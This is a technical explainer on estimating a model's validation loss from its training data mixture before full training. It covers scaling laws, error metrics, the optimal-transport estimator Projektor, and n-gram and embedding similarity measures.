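# Predicting a model's validation performance from its training data mixture before full training

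## The prediction problem and how an estimator is judged

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which a developer combines different sources of data to train a machine-learning model. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually from a mix of web pages, books, news, program code and encyclopedia articles. The proportions affect how well the model performs. Training a large model on every possible mixture would be too expensive, so researchers have built estimators, which predict how well a model trained on a given mixture will perform. Estimators rely on less expensive evidence, such as small training runs or measurements of the data.

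*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Its training mixture was 45% text from a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% text from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used 48% MassiveWeb and 27% books. Testing directly whether this change helped would have required two full training runs that differed only in their mixture, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train a model of this size only once. There are also many mixtures to choose from, since varying six sources in steps of ten percentage points already gives 3,003 possibilities.

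To save computation, developers usually experiment on a proxy model, which is much smaller or more briefly trained than the target model, the full-size model they want. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments as routine at frontier AI companies. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose mixtures for the Olmo 3 language models, used proxies with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 3 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its targets had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training one of those targets takes about as much computation as training 1,100 of the proxies.

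### The formal problem

A domain is one source or category of training data. With $k$ domains, a mixture is a list $h = (h_1, \dots, h_k)$ of non-negative shares that sum to one, where $h_i$ is the probability that the next training example comes from domain $i$. The set of all such lists is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two domains and a triangle for three, with each corner representing training on a single domain. Because the shares sum to one, raising the share of code lowers the share of at least one other domain, so any measured effect of more code is also an effect of less of something else.

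Performance here means validation loss, the trained model's average prediction error on held-out data that represent the intended use. For a language model, this is the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.5, in natural logarithms, means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of $e^{-2.5}$, about 8%.

The quantity to predict is then $L(N, D, h)$, the validation loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens drawn according to $h$. The validation data need not come from any of the training domains. For example, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) predicts losses on OpenHermes, a small dataset that developers use later to align models and that was not in the training mixtures. A developer with several validation sets can fit one estimator for each and add up the predictions.

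Once $L$ is available, the best mixture for a given budget is the point on the simplex where it is lowest. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe this as a nested problem, with an outer search over mixtures and an inner training run for every mixture that the search visits. An estimator replaces the inner run with a function $\hat L(N, D, h)$ that takes moments to evaluate. The notation does hide some things. It assumes that the shares stay fixed throughout training, and it leaves out the settings of the training procedure, even though small changes in those settings can reverse a proxy experiment's verdict on which data are better, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*

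### The Chinchilla formula

For a single fixed mixture, the standard description of how loss depends on scale is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A formula like this, with constants fitted to observed runs, is called a scaling law. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, however well the model is trained, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the further loss from stopping training after $D$ tokens. Both terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, quickly at first and then more slowly.

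Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the original fit was faulty, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a predicted loss of 2.53 (1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, with each term rounded). Doubling the tokens lowers the predicted loss to 2.45.

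The formula does not include the mixture $h$. Its constants depend on the training data, so Shukor and colleagues expect every mixture to have its own $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When the validation data differ from the training data, $E$ reflects both the text itself and a penalty for the mismatch, which a larger model or a longer run does not remove. Predicting the effect of a mixture at every scale therefore means predicting how all five constants change across the simplex.

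### Interpolation and extrapolation

Prediction gets harder as the target run differs more from the runs used to fit the estimator. The easiest case is a new mixture of the same domains at the same scale. Dai and Zheng (2026) tested this case in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, using 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of the same 17 domains. They fitted six estimators to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others, with average errors ranging from 1.5% to 7.0%.

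This is interpolation only if the new mixture lies among the tried ones in its combination of shares as well as in each share. If code and mathematics rose and fell together in all the small runs, those runs contain no information about exchanging one for the other. Predicting the performance of a mixture with much code and little mathematics is then extrapolation, even if each share is within the usual range. *LinMix* (2026) quantifies this for estimators that are linear in the shares. Its bound on the estimation error depends on the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{m}\Pi^{\top}\Pi$, where each row of $\Pi$ is the mixture used in one of the $m$ runs. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some combination of domains hardly varied across the runs. The remedy is to run more proxies or to spread them better over the simplex.

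Predicting loss at a larger scale requires extrapolation. Shukor and colleagues fitted their formulas to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler of their two formulas had an average error of 0.31% on the web collection C4 but 4.45% on Wikipedia, although its error on Wikipedia for the small runs was only 0.92%. A close fit to small runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on large ones, because formulas that agree at one scale can diverge at another. For example, the original Chinchilla constants (unrounded) and the corrected ones both predict a loss of 2.53 at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but 1.79 and 1.88 respectively at a thousand times as many parameters and tokens. No measurement near the smaller scale would have revealed this disagreement.

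Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, got encouraging results with a formula built around the same sum of a constant and two power terms. Its relative errors had a mean and standard deviation under 2% across the scales they had tried, and under 5% when they extrapolated from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. Those extrapolations are short by current standards. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions for large runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. In the comparisons of *ScAn-Bench* (2026), the Chinchilla formula consistently extrapolated loss more accurately than its main rival, a power law from 2020. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling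 laws and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely extrapolate across.

Prediction is hardest when the mixture includes data unlike any already tried. A formula with one coefficient per domain has no coefficient for a domain added after the small runs, and those runs can't be used to estimate one. Developers often face this case. Chen, Murray and colleagues report that the Olmo team repeatedly added, removed, revised and split datasets during development, and their test sequence has five such changes and ends with 64 domains. Without new proxy runs, the only evidence about a new domain is its data and how closely that data resembles other data whose effect is known.

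### Measuring the error

Four measures are common. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between predicted and true loss. Mean relative error divides each difference by the true loss before averaging and is given as a percentage. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the mixtures by predicted and true loss, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Regret is the true loss of the mixture that the estimator ranks first minus the true loss of the best candidate, which is the extra loss from acting on the prediction.

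These measures can disagree completely, as three invented mixtures show.

| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.60 | | | | |
| Estimator A | 2.53 | 2.51 | 2.59 | 0.017 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Estimator B | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 1 | 0 |

Estimator A is about eighteen times as accurate as estimator B, but a developer who follows A trains on the wrong mixture, while B leads to the right one. The predicted gap between two mixtures equals the true gap plus the difference between the two errors. B overestimates every mixture by 0.30, so its errors cancel. A overestimates mixture 1 by 0.03 and underestimates mixture 2 by 0.01, and that difference of 0.04 outweighs the true gap of 0.02 and reverses their predicted order.

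The level of the predicted loss matters when someone must decide whether a planned model will get below a loss of 2.7. Someone relying on B would wrongly rule out all three mixtures. But an offset shared by all the mixtures doesn't affect the choice between them. Developers can therefore use the losses of a small proxy, which are too high for every mixture, to find the right mixture if the order stays the same at full scale. This assumption is known as rank invariance.

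An error figure is therefore informative only when compared with the spread of losses among the candidates. If the candidates' losses lie between 2.500 and 2.5125, a range of 0.5%, then an error of 1% is 0.025, twice that range. An estimator with that error is useless for choosing among them unless nearly all of the error is common to every mixture. Even an estimator that ignores the mixture can have a low relative error. In the table above, guessing 2.54 for all three mixtures gives a mean relative error of only 1.6%. Relative errors look small because much of the loss is constant. In the Chinchilla calculation, $E$ alone accounts for 72% of the total.

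Real candidate mixtures can be about this close. In the Olmix experiments, Chen and colleagues fitted their regression in three ways (to each task, to families of tasks, and to the overall average) and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each recommended mixture. The losses were 0.765, 0.777 and 0.774 bits per byte, so the best and worst differed by 1.6%. The errors of 1.5% to 7.0% that Dai and Zheng measured are about as large as this gap or larger, though they come from other models and other validation data. The Olmix comparison also shows that a better fit does not always give a better mixture. Predictions for task families correlated better with held-out results than predictions of the average did (0.958 against 0.866), but led to a slightly worse mixture, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise in the step from proxy to target.

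The choice between absolute and relative error also matters when the average runs over many domains. In Dai and Zheng's test, an exponential formula had a lower absolute error than a power-law formula called BiMix (0.059 against 0.144) but a higher relative error (6.99% against 2.96%). This can happen because a miss of 0.05 is 2% of a loss of 2.5 but 10% of a loss of 0.5, so relative error gives more weight to misses on low-loss domains. The choice also affects the constants a researcher fits. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data by measuring errors first on the loss and then on its logarithm, which amounts to relative error, and the estimate of $E$ moved from 1.905 to 1.893.

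Regret comes closest to what a developer cares about, but measuring it takes a lot of compute, since someone has to train models on the recommended mixture and on its rivals. Chen and colleagues measured it on their proxies against the best mixture found in each sweep, so the true regret would be larger if there were a better mixture that nobody trained. Searching for the lowest predicted loss also favours mixtures whose losses the estimator understates. In the Olmix experiments, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best at full size. Adding a penalty for straying from the natural proportions of the data led to a mixture that had a worse predicted loss but produced a better model.

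Estimators differ mainly in the evidence they start from. One family measures the optimal transport distance between training and validation data, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other, and converts it into a predicted score. Related methods use other measures of similarity. Mixing laws are explicit formulas for loss as a function of the shares, with constants fitted to small runs at one scale. Black-box regression uses the same kind of runs but learns the function with a general-purpose method, such as an ensemble of decision trees. Another approach trains one model per domain and combines these models to imitate training on a mixture. Scaling laws that include the mixture add $N$ and $D$ to the formula, so they can use small runs to predict the target model's loss.

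## Predicting performance from the optimal transport distance to the validation set

If the training points are piles of earth and the validation points are holes with the same total volume, a transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each pile to each hole. Each plan has a total, found by multiplying the amount moved along each route by the route's length and adding up the results. The optimal transport distance is the smallest total any plan can achieve. A mixture whose data resemble the validation data has a small distance, so a model trained on it should do well on the validation data. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (Kang, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Projektor, an estimator based on this idea. After it is fitted to a few training runs, Projektor can predict the score of a new mixture without training a model on it.

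### The distance and its cost function

Take $n$ training points $z_i$ and $m$ validation points $z'_j$. Each training point starts with mass $1/n$, and each validation point must receive mass $1/m$. A plan $\pi$ is a table in which $\pi_{ij} \ge 0$ is the mass that goes from $z_i$ to $z'_j$, so its rows sum to $1/n$ and its columns to $1/m$. If $C(z, z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$, the distance is

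$$W = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C(z_i, z'_j)$$

The result depends on the choice of $C$. Many datasets consist of pairs of features and labels, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. Photographs can be compared by the ordinary distance between their lists of numbers, but there is no obvious distance between the labels "cat" and "truck". Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, adapted a solution from Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, which measures the distance between two labels by the transport distance between the examples that carry them:

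$$C\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = d(x,x') + c\,W_d(y,y')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between features, $W_d(y,y')$ is the transport distance between the training examples labelled $y$ and the validation examples labelled $y'$, and $c$ is a weight. If a seller labels many dogs as cats, their "cat" examples lie farther from the cats in the validation set, which increases the total distance.

The time needed to compute an exact solution grows with the cube of the problem size, so most implementations add a small penalty that favours spread-out plans. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then find the solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a faster approximation based on one-dimensional projections of the data, and reports that the exact label-aware distance was infeasible to compute for images of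 224 by 224 pixels.

### Why the distance bounds the loss

Suppose training is over, so the model is fixed, and let $\ell(z)$ be its loss on the data point $z$. The function $\ell$ is $k$-Lipschitz if moving from one point to another changes its value by at most $k$ times the distance between them. Moving the training data onto the validation data along the cheapest plan then changes the average loss by at most $k$ times the cost of that plan:

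$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{val}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]\,\big| \le k\,W$$

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem leads to the same result from another direction. It states that, when $C$ is a distance,

$$W = \max_{g} \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{val}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[g]\big)$$

where $g$ ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Since $\ell/k$ is one of these functions, its difference in averages cannot exceed $W$, and multiplying by $k$ gives the inequality. The theorem also implies that no smaller bound would hold for every $k$-Lipschitz loss, because some function $g$ attains the maximum.

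Labels complicate the argument, since two nearly identical photographs may have different ones. Just and colleagues split the change in loss into the part that comes from changing the input and the part that comes from changing the label, and bound each part separately. Their result is

$$\text{validation loss} \le \text{training loss} + k\epsilon\,W + 2kM\delta$$

Here $k$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function with respect to the label and the prediction, $\epsilon$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model with respect to its input, and $M$ bounds the size of labels and outputs. The last term accounts for inconsistent labelling. Roughly, $\delta$ is the probability that a training point and a validation point lie close together but have different labels. *TimeLAVA* (2026) extends the proof to time series, using a cost function suited to them.

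An upper bound on the validation loss can't serve as a prediction while its constant is unknown. If the training loss is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, the validation loss is at most 0.3 with a constant of 1, but at most 2.1 with a constant of 10. A limit of 2.1 is useless for a task with two classes, because a model that always gives both classes even odds has a loss of only 0.69. For deep networks, the constant is rarely known and hard to bound tightly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a guaranteed constant of 10 reached an accuracy of 21.2%, against 39.4% for the unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required loosening the guarantee to $10^{264}$. The true constant may be far smaller, but a guarantee that loose puts no useful limit on the loss.

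Even if the constant were known, the upper limits could rank mixtures in the wrong order. For example, two mixtures with upper limits of 0.3 and 0.4 could have actual losses of 0.25 and 0.15. The training loss is also unknown. It is close to zero for a classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly, so it can be ignored there. A language model's training loss stays well above zero because of the constant $E$ in the Chinchilla formula, and it differs between mixtures because some domains are easier to predict than others.

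### Projektor's two formulas

Kang and colleagues consider a data market in which several sellers each reveal a small sample of their data, called a pilot dataset, and a buyer must decide how much to buy from each. The buyer has a validation set and knows which model to train. Theory suggests a linear relation between distance and loss but gives no usable slope, so their method, Projektor, estimates the line from observed runs. The buyer mixes the pilot data in various proportions and, for each mixture, computes its distance to the validation set, trains the model on it and records the score.

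The simpler version, called CS for "center-scaling", has two coefficients, which least squares fits to the recorded scores:

$$\hat S(h) = a_0 + a_1\,W(h)$$

$\hat S(h)$ is the predicted score of mixture $h$, and $W(h)$ is the distance between its data and the validation set. When the score is accuracy, $a_1$ is negative because accuracy falls as the distance grows. Kang and colleagues describe $a_1$ as an empirical estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but it is an average slope across mixtures, not a bound on how steep the slope can be.

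As an example of CS, suppose half of the validation points lie at 0 and half at 1, while all of source A's points lie at 0 and all of source B's lie at 1. If A's share of the training data is $p$, the optimal plan moves the surplus from one end to the other, so the distance is $|p - 0.5|$. Suppose one run at $p = 0.5$ reaches an accuracy of 90 and another at $p = 1$ reaches 70. The distances are 0 and 0.5, so $a_0 = 90$ and $a_1 = -40$. At $p = 0.7$ the distance is 0.2, and the predicted accuracy is $90 - 40 \times 0.2 = 82$.

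The distance at $p = 0.3$ is also 0.2, so CS predicts 82 there too. This prediction is wrong if B's data are noisy, because 70% of the mixture comes from B. A label-aware cost would detect some kinds of noise, but two mixtures can still be equally far from the validation set and differ in quality.

The second version, PQ for "pseudo-quadratic", deals with this by letting both coefficients vary with the mixture:

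$$\hat S(h) = \Big[b_0 + \sum_i \big(b_{1i}h_i + b_{2i}h_i^2\big)\Big] W(h) + c_0 + \sum_i \big(c_{1i}h_i + c_{2i}h_i^2\big)$$

The bracket lets the slope depend on the mixture, and the remaining terms let the level depend on it too. In the example, suppose a third run, on B alone, reaches an accuracy of only 50. Adding one term gives $90 - 60\,|p - 0.5| + 20\,(p - 0.5)$, which fits all three runs. This formula still predicts 82 at $p = 0.7$, but now predicts 74 at $p = 0.3$. The drawback is that PQ has more coefficients. With three domains, it has 14, of which 12 are independent because the shares sum to one.

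Unlike PQ, CS can score a mixture that includes a domain absent from every fitting run, because it has no coefficients for individual domains. It does need a sample of the new domain to compute the distance. Kang and colleagues did not test this use of CS, since every source in their test mixtures had also appeared in the fitting runs.

### Accuracy on new mixtures

The main experiments used three sources that differed in the classes they contained, with data from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 (photographs), and IMDB (film reviews labelled positive or negative). Kang and colleagues trained a support vector machine on MNIST and neural networks on the other three datasets. They fitted each estimator to mixtures in which one source made up less than 55% of the data, then predicted the accuracy of mixtures in which that source made up 55% or more. The comparison estimators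 use only the shares and the amount of data: a linear formula, a quadratic one, a quadratic one without products of different shares, and a rational formula that Hashimoto proposed in 2021. The table gives the mean absolute error on the test mixtures, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projektor, PQ | 7.27 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 1.16 |
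| Projektor, CS | 4.26 | 1.95 | 1.03 | 1.87 |
| Linear | 28.03 | 6.04 | 4.59 | 7.48 |
| Quadratic without products | 7.27 | 2.90 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 7.27 | 5.22 | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Rational | 27.29 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 7.11 |

PQ has the lowest error on three of the datasets, and CS has the second-lowest on all three. On MNIST, CS has the lowest error, and PQ has exactly the same error as both quadratic formulas. These three formulas also have the same error on the fitting data, 1.63. PQ becomes a quadratic formula when all its $b$ coefficients are zero, so these figures are consistent with a fit that gave the distance no weight. CS, which has two coefficients and a distance, fitted the observed MNIST mixtures less closely than the more flexible PQ, with an error of 3.30, but extrapolated better.

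The comparison has some weaknesses. With three shares that sum to one, the two quadratic formulas can express the same functions, because the square of the third share contains the product of the other two. Fitting them to the same runs should therefore give the same predictions, as it apparently did on MNIST and IMDB. On CIFAR-10, however, their errors are 2.90 and 5.22, which suggests that the fitting procedure considerably affected the results. The rational formula was also at a disadvantage, since Hashimoto designed it to predict the logarithm of the loss and Kang and colleagues had to adapt it to accuracy. With four, five and six sources, its errors reached hundreds of percentage points.

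The advantage over the other formulas held up in further tests on CIFAR-10. Across five ways of dividing the classes among three sources, PQ's error ranged from 1.22 to 2.63 points, compared with 2.90 to 9.42 for the best formula without a distance. CS was less reliable, with errors from 1.07 to 7.07. With four to six sources, errors were 2.5 to 3.4 points for PQ, 2.9 to 4.1 for CS, and 3.9 to 4.7 for the best of the other formulas. Measuring the distance therefore helped less with more sources, and six is still far below the 64 domains in the Olmo team's final set.

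Projektor's error levelled off after only about 15 training runs for CS and 25 for PQ. Each run uses a small dataset but trains the target model itself. Projektor has no term for the number of parameters and cannot predict a large model's score from a small model's.

### Projecting to larger datasets

A buyer who has seen 1,000 examples may want to know the accuracy after training on 10,000. Kang and colleagues assume that, for each mixture, the score changes along a straight line in the logarithm of the number of training examples $D$:

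$$S(D, h) = -\alpha(h)\,\ln D + C(h)$$

When the score is accuracy, $\alpha$ is negative. Both constants depend on the mixture in some unknown way, but two points determine a line. Projektor therefore fits CS or PQ separately at two dataset sizes, $D_0$ and $D_1$, predicts the score of the mixture at both sizes, and extends the line through the two predictions:

$$\hat S(D,h) = \frac{\ln(D/D_0)}{\ln(D_1/D_0)}\,\hat S(D_1,h) - \frac{\ln(D/D_1)}{\ln(D_1/D_0)}\,\hat S(D_0,h)$$

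This step adds no new coefficients, but the buyer has to do the fitting runs at both sizes. In the experiments, $D_1$ was the size of the smallest pilot dataset and $D_0$ was two-thirds of that.

The projection magnifies errors because the two sizes are so close together. For fits at 667 and 1,000 examples and a target of 10,000, the prediction at 1,000 has a weight of about 6.7 and the prediction at 667 has a weight of about −5.7. If the predicted accuracies are 50 at 667 examples and 53 at 1,000, the projected accuracy is 70. If the second prediction were 54, the projection would be nearly 77. When the errors of the two predictions are independent and each is typically one point, the typical error of the projection is $\sqrt{6.7^2 + 5.7^2}$, or nearly nine points. An error shared by both predictions carries over to the projection unchanged, because the weights sum to one.

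A smaller $D_0$ would reduce the error. With fits at 100 and 1,000 examples, the weights would be 2 and −1, and independent one-point errors in the fits would produce an error of about 2.2 points in the prediction. But the straight line would then have to hold from 100 examples upward. It cannot hold indefinitely, since a rising line eventually predicts an accuracy above 100%, whereas the Chinchilla formula levels off as the data grow.

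The measured errors were much smaller than nine points. Kang and colleagues made three CIFAR-10 sources with partly wrong labels and projected from 1,000 examples to sizes between 2,000 and 10,000. The average error was below two points for PQ and slightly above two for CS. Independent one-point errors in the two fits would have produced an average of around five points over these sizes, so the fits' errors were probably either largely shared or well below one point. Shared errors are plausible because both fits use the same pilot data. In a harder test with unlabeled sources, the distance used only the images. The errors at 10,000 examples were mostly within 5%, with a maximum just under 10%. For an object detector pretrained on other images, projections from 1,000 driving photographs stayed within 0.4 points of the measured precision. Kang and colleagues list magnified error at larger scales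 among the method's limitations.

The projection also lets the ranking of the mixtures change with the amount of data. In the linear, quadratic and rational formulas, the effect of dataset size is added to the effect of the mixture, so the mixture that is best at 1,000 examples is best at every size (rank invariance). Projektor instead gives each mixture its own slope. If mixture X goes from 50 to 53 between the two fitting sizes and mixture Y goes from 51 to 53.5, Y is ahead at both sizes, but the projection to 10,000 examples puts X ahead by 70.0 to 67.7. An error of half a point in one of the predictions would be enough to produce or undo this reversal.

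Only PQ can make full use of this freedom. CS ranks mixtures by distance alone, and a mixture's distance is about the same at both fitting sizes, apart from sampling effects. Its projection therefore either keeps the whole order or, if the fitted slopes differ enough, reverses it.

### Searching for the best mixture

To find the mixture with the highest predicted score, Projektor starts at an arbitrary point on the simplex and repeatedly moves in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. This requires the rate at which the distance changes with each share, which comes almost free. A solver that computes the distance through its dual form also returns a number $f$ for each training point, called a potential, which gives the rate at which the distance would change if that point had more mass. Total mass must stay at one, so extra mass for one point has to come from others. Just and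 colleagues correct for this with what they call a calibrated gradient. For a whole domain it becomes

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial h_i} = \bar f_i - \bar f_{\text{others}}$$

the average potential of the points from domain $i$ minus the average potential of all other points. In the earlier example at $p = 0.7$, this difference is 1 for source A, because each further increase in A's share adds the same amount to the distance. With a slope of −40, the predicted accuracy falls by 0.4 for each additional percentage point of A, so the search reduces A's share until it reaches 0.5.

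Kang and colleagues argue that the problem is convex, which would guarantee that the search ends at the best predicted mixture. Their proof assumes that $a_1$ is positive, but for accuracy it is negative. The guarantee still holds for CS at a single dataset size. The distance is convex in the shares, so a negative multiple of it is concave, and a concave function has no local maximum below its global maximum. The guarantee does not extend to PQ, which multiplies the distance by a quadratic function of the shares, or automatically to the projection, which subtracts one predicted score from another. For both, it makes sense to run the search from several starting points.

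In a test on CIFAR-10, three sources each revealed 1,500 examples, and the budget was 10,000. A model trained on PQ's mixture was 72% accurate, compared with 70% for CS, 68% for the best competing method and 67% for equal shares. Three of the competing methods put the whole budget into a single source and reached only 31% to 37%. A linear formula leads to this choice because its highest value is always at a corner of the simplex, where all the data come from one source. Projektor's predictions for its chosen mixtures were within 2.2 points of the measured accuracy. Errors of this size are small enough to rule out the single-source choices, but they are about half of the five-point difference between equal shares and PQ's mixture. On ImageNet-100, with a budget of 50,000 images, the chosen mixture improved on existing methods by 3%.

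### Later work and language models

Projektor's only experiment with text was on classifying film reviews. Later work on language models has mostly used optimal transport to choose training data, without predicting a score. *TSDS* (2024) and *TAROT* (2024) select examples for fine-tuning. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a variant of *TAROT* selected less than 0.5% of the available data and matched or beat methods that selected 5%. *RAD-TFM* (2026) comes closer to the mixture problem. For models that make predictions from tables, it sets the shares of several generators of artificial data by minimising the transport distance to a reference dataset. For a fixed amount of data, CS would choose the same mixture, since its predicted accuracy is highest where the distance is lowest. CS needs its fitted coefficients only to predict the accuracy itself. *Domain2Vec* (2025), which matches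 language-model mixtures to a validation set, mentions optimal transport as an option but uses another measure.

For fine-tuning, the distance between the new data and the validation set can be the wrong quantity to measure. *Get more for less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024), which worked with language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, gives the example of a model trained on 99% cat examples and 1% dog examples, whose new task is half cats and half dogs. A fine-tuning set with equal parts of each has a distance of zero to the task, but a set of only dogs would help more because the model has already learned about cats. A set of only cats would be nearly useless, yet it is just as far from the task as the all-dog set, so CS would predict the same score for both.

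This happens because a short round of fine-tuning leaves the model with a blend of old and new data. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the new data, the relevant distance is from the blend, $\lambda \cdot \text{new} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{old}$, to the task. *Get more for less* therefore selects the examples that reduce this distance fastest. Predicting scores would also require a value for $\lambda$ and a sample of the original training data. Projektor's successful test with the driving photographs is consistent with this, since the detector went through the new images 30 times, which probably gave them a large weight.

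The most direct evidence on whether distance predicts a language model's performance comes from Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They ordered a large pool of instructions paired with responses by similarity to a small set of examples from a target task, divided the pool into ten groups from nearest to farthest, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on 500 examples from each group. The experiment covered five tasks, including mathematics, programming and question answering. For a formula like CS to work, the loss on the target examples should rise steadily from the nearest group to the farthest.

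The result depended on how the researchers converted text into vectors. One method uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Under this method, the loss rose with distance on all five tasks, and the nearest group always had the lowest loss. Two other methods use the model's internal activations or a separate text encoder. Their distances correlated only weakly with the loss, so a straight line fitted to them would predict almost nothing. In some cases the farthest group had the lowest loss. Nayak and colleagues ranked examples by pairwise similarity and did not compute a full transport distance, but a transport distance uses the same vectors in its cost function.

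A distance that predicts loss may not predict the task score a developer wants. Models trained on the groups nearest by text-encoder distance outperformed those trained on the groups nearest by gradient distance on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. In tests with newer models and another pool of instructions, gradient distances still tracked loss but tracked task performance less consistently.

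Nayak and colleagues also prove a bound like the earlier ones. It shows that nearby data can still produce a poor model if the selected examples are too noisy or contradictory for the model to fit, or if no single model does well on both the selected data and the target task. Their analysis of random selection suggests a problem with measuring distance itself. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the distance between a random sample of $B$ points and the pool it came from can shrink as slowly as $B^{-1/d}$. The gradient method uses 8,192 dimensions, and at that rate, going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce the distance by only 0.04%. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions, so the true rate may be much better. But when the rate is slow, most of the measured distance comes from having too few samples and is common to all mixtures. A fitted constant such as $a_0$ can absorb that common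 part, but the estimator must then rely on small differences between large numbers.

Using gradients also gives up some of the method's savings in compute, because computing them requires a forward and a backward pass of a model over every example in the pool. Nayak and colleagues found that gradients from a model with 135 million parameters can stand in for those from larger models, which reduces the compute considerably.

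## Other measures of data similarity and why distance can mislead

Transport distances and gradients take a lot of computation over a large text collection, so developers often compare datasets with simpler statistics. Some count words, and others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. Both kinds rely on the same assumption as the optimal transport estimator, that a model does better on validation data that resemble its training data.

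### What the cheaper measures compare

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of distinct n-grams in the validation set that also occur in the training data. Coverage ignores frequency, so an n-gram that occurs once in the training data counts as much as one that occurs a million times.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes frequency into account. If $P(g)$ is the frequency of n-gram $g$ in the validation data and $Q(g)$ is its frequency in the training data, then

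$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_g P(g) \ln \frac{P(g)}{Q(g)}$$

Suppose the validation text consists of two words in equal parts, and the training text has them in a ratio of 80 to 20. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22. This is how much higher the validation loss is for a model that has learned only the training word frequencies than for one that knows the validation frequencies. Real language models also learn from context, and word frequencies don't show how that affects the loss.

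If one of the two words were missing from the training text, the divergence would be infinite. Longer n-grams are often missing, so Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, replaced KL with a measure that still works when some are missing. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, instead assigned all one- and two-word n-grams to 10,000 buckets and compared the bucket frequencies. Their method selected 100 million documents from a larger collection in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

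The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each dataset with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Any two datasets with no n-grams in common get the maximum, even if one pair is much closer in meaning than another. A transport distance can still distinguish such pairs.

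Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human text. It embeds passages from the two datasets being compared, groups them into clusters and calculates the share of each dataset in each cluster. It then blends the two sets of cluster frequencies in every proportion and computes the KL divergence of each dataset from each blend. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve formed by plotting the two divergences against each other after rescaling. The score is 1 when the cluster frequencies are identical and close to 0 when they are very different.

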